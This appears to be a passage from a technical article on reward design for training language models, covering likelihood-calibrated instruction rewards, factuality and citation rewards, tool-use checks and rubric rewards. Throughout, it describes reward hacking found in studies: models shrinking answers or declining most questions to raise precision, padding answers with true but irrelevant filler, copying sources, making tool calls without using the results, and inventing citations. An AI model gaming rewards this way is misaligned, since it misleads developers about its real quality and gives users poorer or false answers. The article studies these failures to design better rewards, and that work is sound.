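Goldstein and colleagues instead put requirements about the content into the prompt and had a judge check them as part of the reward. Answers stayed several hundred words long, but the score on IFBench rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for training on program checks alone.

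### How CALIF calibrates the reward

Yoon and colleagues developed a method that needs no reward model or judge, called Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF). It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, which the checks measure. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which a reward based only on checks leaves out. The second factor would be low for "1 2 3 4 5", since a model asked for a water notice would rarely write it.

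CALIF estimates the second factor with a frozen copy of the starting model. VR-CLI and NOVER use the likelihood of a reference answer, but CALIF uses the likelihood of the policy's own response and needs no reference answer:

1. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The frozen model computes the average log-probability per token of both responses, given only the request. The value for the constrained response is the lower limit, and the value for the unconstrained response is the upper limit.
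3. During training, it computes the same average for each rollout.
4. Below the lower limit, the rollout keeps its ordinary reward, which is the average of the checks. Between the limits, it gets a bonus of 0.1 if it passes at least one check. Above the upper limit, its total reward is 0.

If the lower limit happens to exceed the upper one, no rollout gets a bonus, and those above the upper limit still get 0.

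Suppose the limits for the water notice are −1.5 and −0.8, and the averages under the frozen model are −1.2 for E and −4 for F. E receives 1.1 and F receives 1. The difference is small, but in a group with one E and three answers like F, GRPO's rescaling again gives E an advantage of +1.73. So the bonus matters most when several rollouts pass the same checks. This probably explains why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in Yoon and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B.

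The upper limit prevents the policy from raising its likelihood through repetition, the exploit seen with BARTScore. The same small model shows what each part of the method does:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (of 100) | Response quality (of 10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
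| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. When it was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

### Is CALIF's smaller gain worth it?

Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and on the Tulu 3 model. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 34.64 with CALIF and to 44.93 with training on checks alone, so CALIF achieved about 43% of the gain from checks alone. Response quality rose from 4.51 to 4.59 with CALIF but fell to 2.96 with checks alone.

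Much of the gain that CALIF gave up had come from poor answers. When training on checks turned a failed constraint into a passed one, response quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

Three other benchmarks use written criteria to assess both the constraints and the substance of an answer. CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and training on checks alone did so in 14. Averaging the published results over the five configurations gives:

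| Measure | Before training | Checks only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, answers meeting every criterion | 28.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| FollowBench, answers meeting every constraint | 62.0 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness and factuality | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |
| ComplexBench, format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |

AdvancedIF is the most informative of these for judging the trade, because an answer has to meet every criterion at once. Training on checks alone raised constraint satisfaction by 18 points but didn't improve the AdvancedIF score, while CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by less than 8 points and improved the AdvancedIF score by 3.5. For most uses, then, CALIF's better score is worth the smaller gain in constraint satisfaction. Training on checks alone did better only on format and length, which are closest to what its reward measures.

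Judges are a reasonable alternative when the extra computation is available. Yoon and colleagues replaced CALIF's likelihood test with a 30-billion-parameter judge in two configurations. Response quality was higher with the judge than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for Tulu 3, and 5.32 against 4.95 for the larger Qwen3 model with reasoning), but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The judge used the same instructions as the final quality evaluation, which may have favored it.

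CALIF's limits come from the starting model's responses, so it also depends on how well that model answers requests. It is better suited to preserving quality than to raising it. It is also a weak test of accuracy. Swapping the two days in Answer E would make only a few tokens less probable, so the average could stay between the limits. The notice would then receive the full reward and the bonus despite giving residents the wrong day.

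## Rewarding supported claims and citations

Answer C, the notice with the two days swapped, scores well under many of the rewards described so far because they don't check whether a statement is true. Factuality rewards check this by splitting an answer into claims and comparing each claim with documents, so they don't need a reference answer. They do need good evidence and language models that can extract and judge the claims.

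### From an answer to a score

Researchers developed these scores to evaluate models before using them as rewards. FActScore (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information. Its extraction method only suits biographies, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out. VeriScore (2024), which also served to check the model trained on BLEU, covers a wider range of topics and works in three steps:

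1. A language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or contradict, taking nearby sentences into account.
2. A program searches the web for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the search results support the claim.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give the formulas that turn these verdicts into a score. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them:

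- precision = S ÷ T;
- recall = min(S ÷ K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims expected in a good answer;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For the water notice, the evidence would be the building manager's message, plus web pages for general statements. A good notice makes three claims, one each about the day, the hours and the reason. "Please store some water on Monday" is a request, so it doesn't count as a claim. A new Answer G consists only of "Water off Tuesday."

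| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 with K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good paraphrase | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: broken text | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| C: days swapped | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| G: "Water off Tuesday." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

C now scores well below A, and D loses credit for its false claim about lead. But the score excludes everything phrased as an instruction, including D's other advice and C's request to store water on the wrong day. B gets perfect precision because the score measures facts and not writing. G also gets perfect precision, although it omits when residents should fill their jugs and when the water will return.

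### Saying less

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* why precision favors answers like G. A model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty, and both answers have a precision of 1. They saw this effect even before using reinforcement learning, when they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Across six sets of questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

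Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case when they retrained five published factuality methods. One of them, FAITH, trains the model on short answers to quiz-like questions. After its supervised stage, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Among the five methods, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, and its F1 score was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

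A policy can also earn reward by declining to answer. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, apart from terms for format and reasoning. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. This exceeds 1 only when p is above two-thirds, so a policy that would be right 60% of the time earns more by declining. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the policy declining about 97% of questions or more. A run that followed the original paper's settings, including its supervised stage, avoided this collapse.

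The KnowRL model that its developers released nevertheless declines most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On 500 of these questions, it declined 93.0%, up from 10.2% for the model it started from, and gave two correct answers, down from nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because accuracy was calculated only on attempted questions.

Including recall lowers G's score, but the designer has to choose K. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in a collection of answers, so it depends on whose answers they collect. When Amatya and colleagues computed K from different collections of models, the F1 scores of identical responses shifted by more than 0.1. Another remedy, for training on pairs of better and worse answers, is to match their lengths. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, so that the model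 could not learn to prefer the shorter answer.

### Adding true but irrelevant claims

For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues rewarded the number of supported claims directly. Their full reward has three terms:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. W, which measures relevance and general quality, is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the judge and the starting model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

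Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues note that it also favors answers with more claims at the same precision. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with three scores 0.75 and one with fifty scores 0.98. The precision term therefore discourages answers like G even without the detail term.

VeriScore originally took about two minutes to score a response, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by processing the claims in parallel. They then trained on about 4,000 questions with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For the final evaluation, they scored answers with the original VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each one with the starting model's answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's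 answer.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

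Training on precision alone did not reduce the number of supported facts, probably because of the added 1. Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures further but produced the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer tracking only precision and claim counts would have had good reason to choose this run.

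Amatya and colleagues call such statements filler claims. Filler raises precision as well as detail because general facts are easier to get right than specific ones. If a policy adds twenty true facts about water to Answer C, the evidence supports 22 of its 23 claims. The precision term then rises from 0.50 to 0.92, above the 0.75 for A, the good paraphrase. Repetition can have the same effect. VeriScore counted two claims that a woman was a community leader as separate supported facts, although they differed only in "a" and "an."

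### Drifting off the question

An answer can contain so much filler that it is no longer about its subject. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" and answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with Chen and colleagues' reward but left out the relevance term, and the model gave similar answers. When asked for a biography of a humorist named Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 on the precision term. When asked about a garden designer, it gave general facts about garden design and scored 0.93.

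The relevance term is meant to prevent this. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points, and they chose this version as their main model. The win rate fell below 50% again when they gave the detail term ten times as much weight.

The relevance term is too small, adding at most 0.1, while filler can raise the precision term by several tenths. If the judge prefers A to the starting model's notice, A's total rises to 0.85, still below the 0.92 that C earns with its twenty facts about water. Chen and colleagues also had no human ratings, which they considered too expensive. Their evidence that the answers stayed helpful comes from GPT-4o, though GPT-4o did not supply the reward.

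### How common is filler?

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published their comparison of the five methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and used VeriScore to score the results on 495 requests for biographies and 253 general requests. They also asked short factual questions. No method clearly improved on the original model. They found only two significant gains, both after removing irrelevant claims. One was an artifact of FAITH's one-word answers, and the other was a 0.017 increase in F1 on biographies with Chen and colleagues' method.

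About two-fifths of the long responses contained filler, counting every method that answers at length. For Chen and colleagues' method, the share was 36% on biographies, and responses with more filler earned a higher reward on average. But the untrained model also wrote irrelevant claims. Removing them lowered precision as follows:

| Model | Biographies | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% to 28.3% | 61.8% to 49.1% |
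| Trained with Chen and colleagues' reward | 34.2% to 30.1% | 62.4% to 47.1% |

Training reduced the loss on biographies and increased it on general requests, so these results don't show that the reward made filler more common overall. The run was also short, at 400 steps, or about a tenth of the original training, and it updated only a small set of added parameters. The average reward barely rose. The comparison shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but it gives little evidence of how much filler a full run would produce.

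The two-fifths figure may also be too high. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the labels marking a claim relevant but only 55% of those marking one irrelevant. The researchers also confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

VeriScore's verdicts also depend on which evidence the search finds, because a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the methods. Training a policy on such a reward would encourage it to state well-documented facts, even when other facts would be more useful.

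Other rewards in the comparison mostly measured something besides factuality when applied to long answers. KnowRL's factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but a general question doesn't name a page. Its format term gave no useful signal either, because the model never wrote the expected tags. FAITH's reward model accepts an answer that is contained in the correct one, so it can reward incomplete answers. Chen and colleagues' reward ranked its own model's responses highest only because every other model's responses failed its format check and got −1.

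### Binary and continuous rewards

A continuous reward such as precision lets many true claims make up for a false one. A binary reward could instead give the whole answer 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Answer C would then get 0, even with twenty true facts about water added. Adding filler can't raise this reward, and it can lower it if the documents contradict an added claim.

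The same rule gives G the full reward, so it does not discourage short answers. Long answers are more likely to contain at least one error and fail, just as they are more likely to break a constraint that applies to every word. If every rollout in a GRPO group fails, a rollout with one error gets no more credit than one with ten.

Luo and colleagues compared a continuous VeriScore reward with a binary reward based on retrieved documents. The table gives average VeriScore F1 over five sets of questions, on a 100-point scale:

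| Starting model | No further training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards produced F1 scores within a point of each other on every model. Both raised the Llama model's score by more than six points and slightly lowered the smallest Qwen model's, so the starting model mattered far more than the type of reward. F1 doesn't measure relevance, so this comparison can't show whether the binary reward led to less filler.

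Luo and colleagues got better results by using the same claim checks to prepare supervised training data. They labeled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that VeriScore marked as supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or weaken content from unreliable steps. Training on the labeled reasoning and rewritten answers raised the averages to between 63.23 and 73.05, and all four models scored higher than they did with either reward. This method doesn't optimize the policy against VeriScore, although the score still determines which content stays in the training data.

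### Rewarding citations

Some systems have to show where each claim comes from. A deep research agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes a report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained such an agent with 8 billion parameters. Each citation in its reports points to a snippet of retrieved text by an identifier. Most of the reward came from written criteria that changed during training, but the researchers added a separate reward for citations with three components:

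- **Format** is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent actually retrieved.
- **Recall** measures whether the cited snippets support a claim. A judge model gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 otherwise. It is also 1 for a claim without a citation.

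For each claim, the program combines recall and precision into an F1 score. The reward is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format

Suppose a resident asks whether boiled tap water is safe to drink after the pipe repairs, and the agent's answer makes four claims:

| Claim | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling kills bacteria | Snippet 1, which confirms it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
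| Boiling removes lead | Snippet 2, which contradicts it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs can release lead for weeks | Snippet 3, which confirms the release but not the duration, and snippet 9, which doesn't exist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The water was off from 9 to 1 | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.67. Three of the four cited identifiers exist, so the format score is 0.75. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.70, despite the dangerous claim about lead.

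An answer whose citations all exist but support none of its claims still gets a reward of 0.4. An agent can also earn the full reward by copying sentences from its sources and citing them, because a source always supports its own words and the citation reward doesn't measure whether the copied text answers the question. Shao and colleagues give this kind of copying as an example of reward hacking that their changing criteria can penalize.

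The citation reward may have contributed little to the final result. Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without it and found comparable performance. They concluded that the written criteria produced the gains. Even so, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, gave a similar term a weight of 0.2 in a later agent's reward, compared with 0.5 for the written criteria.

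### Searching without using the results

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the agent for searching. The score is the number of non-empty queries divided by three, capped at 1. An agent can therefore earn full credit by running three searches and ignoring the results.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this problem tool-call hacking. They define it as earning a high reward for correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers while the reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Such an agent might make the calls but answer from what it learned in earlier training. It would answer familiar questions correctly, but its searches wouldn't protect it from errors on unfamiliar ones. These errors are harder to notice than those from a misused calculator, which are often visibly wrong.

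Proof-of-Use first makes the agent state what it is using. Every retrieved passage gets an identifier. After each search, the agent has to begin its next reasoning step by stating whether the results were helpful, with "yes" or "no," and listing the passages it relies on. The step earns +1 if three conditions hold, and −1 otherwise:

- the tags have the correct format;
- a "yes" comes with at least one identifier and a "no" with none;
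- every identifier belongs to a passage that the tool returned.

A rollout's citation score is the average over these steps, or 0 if the agent never searched. An agent can still satisfy all three conditions by always writing "yes" and naming the first passage on the list.

Ma and colleagues therefore added a reward that tests whether the agent's statement depends on the evidence. When the agent has called a passage helpful, the program degrades the supporting evidence and measures the probability of "yes" again:

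reward = probability of "yes" with the original evidence − probability with the degraded evidence

Suppose the agent cites a passage about lead in tap water, and the program removes the relevant sentences. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the step earns a reward of 0.7. If the agent writes "yes" after every search, the probability stays at 0.9 when the sentences are removed, so the step earns nothing.

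This reward scores only the one-word verdict, not the reasoning that follows it, so an agent could learn to judge passages correctly and still answer from memory. Ma and colleagues partly address this with another reward for agreement between the final answer and the retrieved evidence. During training, they also shift the emphasis from the individual steps to the correctness of the final answer.

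Proof-of-Use tracked how evenly agents spread their calls over the available tools, as a sign of tool-call hacking. An earlier agent, DeepResearcher, came to rely on fewer tools as training went on, while the Proof-of-Use agent settled at an intermediate spread. This measure is indirect, because relying on one tool can be the right choice. DR Tulu, for example, used its search engine for scientific papers in 90% of its calls on a test about scientific literature. Altering the evidence is a more direct test, because the agent's verdict is supposed to depend on the evidence alone.

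### Are fabricated citations reward hacking?

DR Tulu's format check can detect an invented source because every valid citation must match a retrieved snippet. A language model without search can cite anything, so checking that a source exists requires looking it up in the published literature. If raters or reward models give credit for citations without checking them, training might teach a model to invent sources.

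Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea in a study published in November 2026. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis plan were fixed before any model answered a question. It used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, divided equally into three types:

- questions with well-known sources;
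- questions whose sources exist but are obscure;
- questions about invented subjects, for which no source exists.

Twelve models with downloadable weights answered every question under four prompts. The models came from three families, each with a base model and versions from three later stages of training. The first later stage was supervised, and the other two used preferences between answers or reinforcement learning. Naboulsi checked the citations in the resulting 43,200 answers against databases of papers and court cases. A language model with web search reviewed the citations that the databases did not confirm, and later some that they did confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

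The clearest effect came from asking for at least two citations:

| Models | Plain question | Question with a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% fabricated | 0.8% fabricated |
| After further training | 34.2% fabricated | 73.7% fabricated |

Longer answers cannot explain the increase. When the prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources, the trained models' fabrication rate was 28 points lower than when it asked for citations. The fall among base models is less meaningful, because they mostly stopped citing anything. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like the trained models. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

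The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. Fabrication on these questions did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With three more models, the difference was again not significant and was slightly in the opposite direction.

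Most of the increase in fabrication had occurred by the end of the supervised stage. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised training and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate example answers and doesn't maximize a reward, so reward hacking during these runs cannot explain most of the increase.

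Naboulsi also tested whether a crude reward would favor the trained models, using a preference model that scored only surface features of the citations. It scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, so the higher scores came almost entirely from having more citations. DR Tulu's separate format reward has a similar weakness, because it gives credit for including at least one citation without checking it.

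Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven." The absolute fabrication rates are uncertain because the automatic checks found only 78% of the fabrications in a sample that Naboulsi labeled alone. The large differences between prompts are more reliable, but they have a simpler explanation than reward hacking. Further training makes models better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it can't recall will invent them. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that changes the reward during training and measures how often the resulting models fabricate.

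## Turning a rubric into a reward

Program checks cover only what code can measure, and factuality rewards cover only claims. A rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for judging an answer, can also cover qualities such as whether a notice tells residents how to prepare, however it is worded. A language model called the training judge reads each rollout and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is calculated from these verdicts.

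### The formula and the water notice

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the verdicts into a weighted average:

reward = Σ (weight × verdict) ÷ Σ weights

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has. RLVR is the special case with a single, checkable criterion.

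Suppose the rubric for the water notice has four criteria. The notice should say that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 (weight 5), give the reason (2), tell residents to store water beforehand (3) and name a contact (2).

| Answer | Day and time | Reason | Storing water | Contact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good paraphrase | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10/12 |
| B: broken text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/12 |
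| C: days swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/12 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12/12 |

A scores well although it shares few words with the reference notice, and C comes last because it fails the most important criterion. D comes first because it includes a phone number. No criterion covers D's unrequested advice, so the advice doesn't lower its score, even though it includes a false claim about lead.

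The designer could add a criterion of weight −4 for false statements. Gunjal and colleagues turn such criteria around, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. The points also count toward the total:

reward = (weights of criteria met + weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

A now scores 14/16, and D stays at 12 points, for 12/16. Another convention subtracts 4 points for the fault and divides by the positive weights only, which gives 10/12 for A and 8/12 for D. The two conventions produce identical advantages under GRPO because, within one prompt, their scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The advantages differ if the designer raises negative totals to zero or uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

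The penalty ranks A above D but may not make D less likely. In a group of all four answers, A's advantage is +1.04 and D's is +0.60, so the update still makes the claim about lead more likely. The penalty would need a weight of about 10, twice that of the day and time, to bring D below the group's average.

### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

The formula requires a separate verdict on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The single rating worked best overall. It raised scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a rating from the same judge without a rubric. They describe fixed weights as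 brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret.

A single rating also requires fewer decisions than separate verdicts on each criterion, about 16 per prompt instead of 120 with 16 rollouts and an average of 7.5 criteria.

Separate verdicts also let a developer see which criteria a rising reward comes from and use code to judge any criterion it can check. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* argues that weighted criteria provide partial credit. Its judge also receives source documents that the policy never sees. A judge with a document about lead in tap water would be more likely to catch D's false claim.

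A verdict can also be finer than yes or no. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that yes-or-no checklists are easy to combine but coarse, while written critiques are expressive but hard to convert into a number. A scale that describes each of several levels of quality is a compromise between the two.

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes and found that rubrics improved the policies' final scores most with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters. The scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

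### Who writes the criteria

Experts wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, the best-known collection. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 different criteria. OpenAI designed it as a test, but researchers have since trained models on part of it.

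Guidelines for writing criteria aim to make each one easy to judge. The experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on travel planning and research agents, had to make every criterion a single assertion that a judge can verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives a language model rules for writing negative criteria about coding agents. Each should name an observable fault, not merely the lack of a good quality, and none should mirror a positive criterion. For example, a rubric for a notice that included both "gives a contact" and "gives no contact" would count the contact twice.

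Expert time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt while reading a reference answer. The reference can then guide the criteria without penalizing other wordings. To compare sources of criteria, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The judge gave a single rating in every run with a rubric:

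| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Criteria written by the model did about as well as those written by physicians when the model had reference answers, and worse when it didn't. Changing which model wrote the criteria had a smaller effect. Without references, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2% across six models, from Qwen-7B to GPT-4o. Good reference answers therefore seem more valuable than a larger model for writing criteria.

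A rubric can draw on sample answers as well as a reference answer. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had small models write answers of varying quality to each instruction. A larger model then read the answers and listed the ways an answer could fail. A checklist written from the instruction alone risks merely repeating it. On FollowBench, policies trained on the checklists drawn from sample answers satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists written from the instruction alone.

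Model-written criteria also tend to be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on agent safety, compared rubrics from three leading models with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that people mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague.

### General or specific, coarse or fine

The easiest rubric to write is a fixed list, such as "the response is concise" and "the response contains correct information," that applies to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that such a list did worse than prompt-specific criteria because it missed what each prompt required and how answers to it usually fail. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that, when people wrote the criteria, rubrics for individual questions were better than broader ones at distinguishing good answers from bad.

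General criteria can still cover faults that a prompt-specific list leaves out. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added one criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires an answer to address the request directly, without off-topic information, and to match the request's context. D would fail this criterion because of its advice about drips and fruit.

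Coarse criteria cause a different problem as the policy improves. Once every rollout meets them all, they give GRPO nothing to learn from. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a collection of about 110,000 prompts with criteria that are hard to satisfy:

1. A language model writes criteria from the prompt, a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics.
2. Several models do this independently, and another step merges their lists, removing duplicates and conflicts.
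3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent response exceptional.

Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model, earns only about 0.6 out of 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with criteria from successive versions of the procedure:

| Criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
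|---|---|---|
| From one model and the prompt alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With the harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Each step helped, though some of the gains were small. The gain was larger when Li, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the criteria for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. But the new criteria also came from much newer models, so the procedure may not explain the whole increase.

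Finer criteria can give partial credit for a dangerous error. Suppose the designer splits the notice's first criterion into the day (2 points) and the hours (3 points). C has the right hours, so its score rises from 2/12 to 5/12, the same as B's. A fact that is useful only as a whole should stay in one criterion.

### Weights and penalties

Weights can come from the writer of the criteria or from fixed categories. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model rate each criterion's importance from 0 to 100. Gunjal and colleagues weighted criteria by label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

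The exact weights may matter less than expected. Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 38.8% when they removed the labels and 37.2% with the full rubrics. The score fell to 34.9% when they kept only the essential criteria. This suggests that designers should put more effort into covering the important parts of an answer than into tuning the weights.

Negative criteria have not helped in experiments. In Gunjal and colleagues' test, the score was 37.2% with or without them. The researchers suggest that a model struggles to predict the policy's most serious mistakes. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' runs, adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria.

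The water notice illustrates both difficulties. The criterion "Contains a false statement" covers every error, but the judge has to check the whole answer and know that boiling doesn't remove lead. "Claims that boiling removes lead" is easy to check, but the designer would have to anticipate the claim. These results therefore don't show that penalties are unnecessary, and D still beats A without one.

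The sign of a penalty is also easy to get wrong. One chemistry criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' data, with a weight of −1, is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. A "yes" from the judge means the answer avoided the mistake, so using the −1 directly would punish correct answers. A medical criterion with the same weight reads "Does not mention the risks" of a treatment, so a "yes" is bad. If the judge took that wording literally, the positive weight the researchers used for pitfalls would reward leaving out the risks.

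### Choosing the judge

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared model judges with people on 940 criteria. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 30 billion, and larger judges reached at most 0.80. Training results kept improving with judge size after agreement had mostly levelled off. The HealthBench score was 60.3 with the 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with the 30-billion one and 66.2 with a 120-billion one. So a judge that agrees well with people on a fixed set of answers can still be a noticeably worse source of reward than a larger judge.

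### Results beyond medicine

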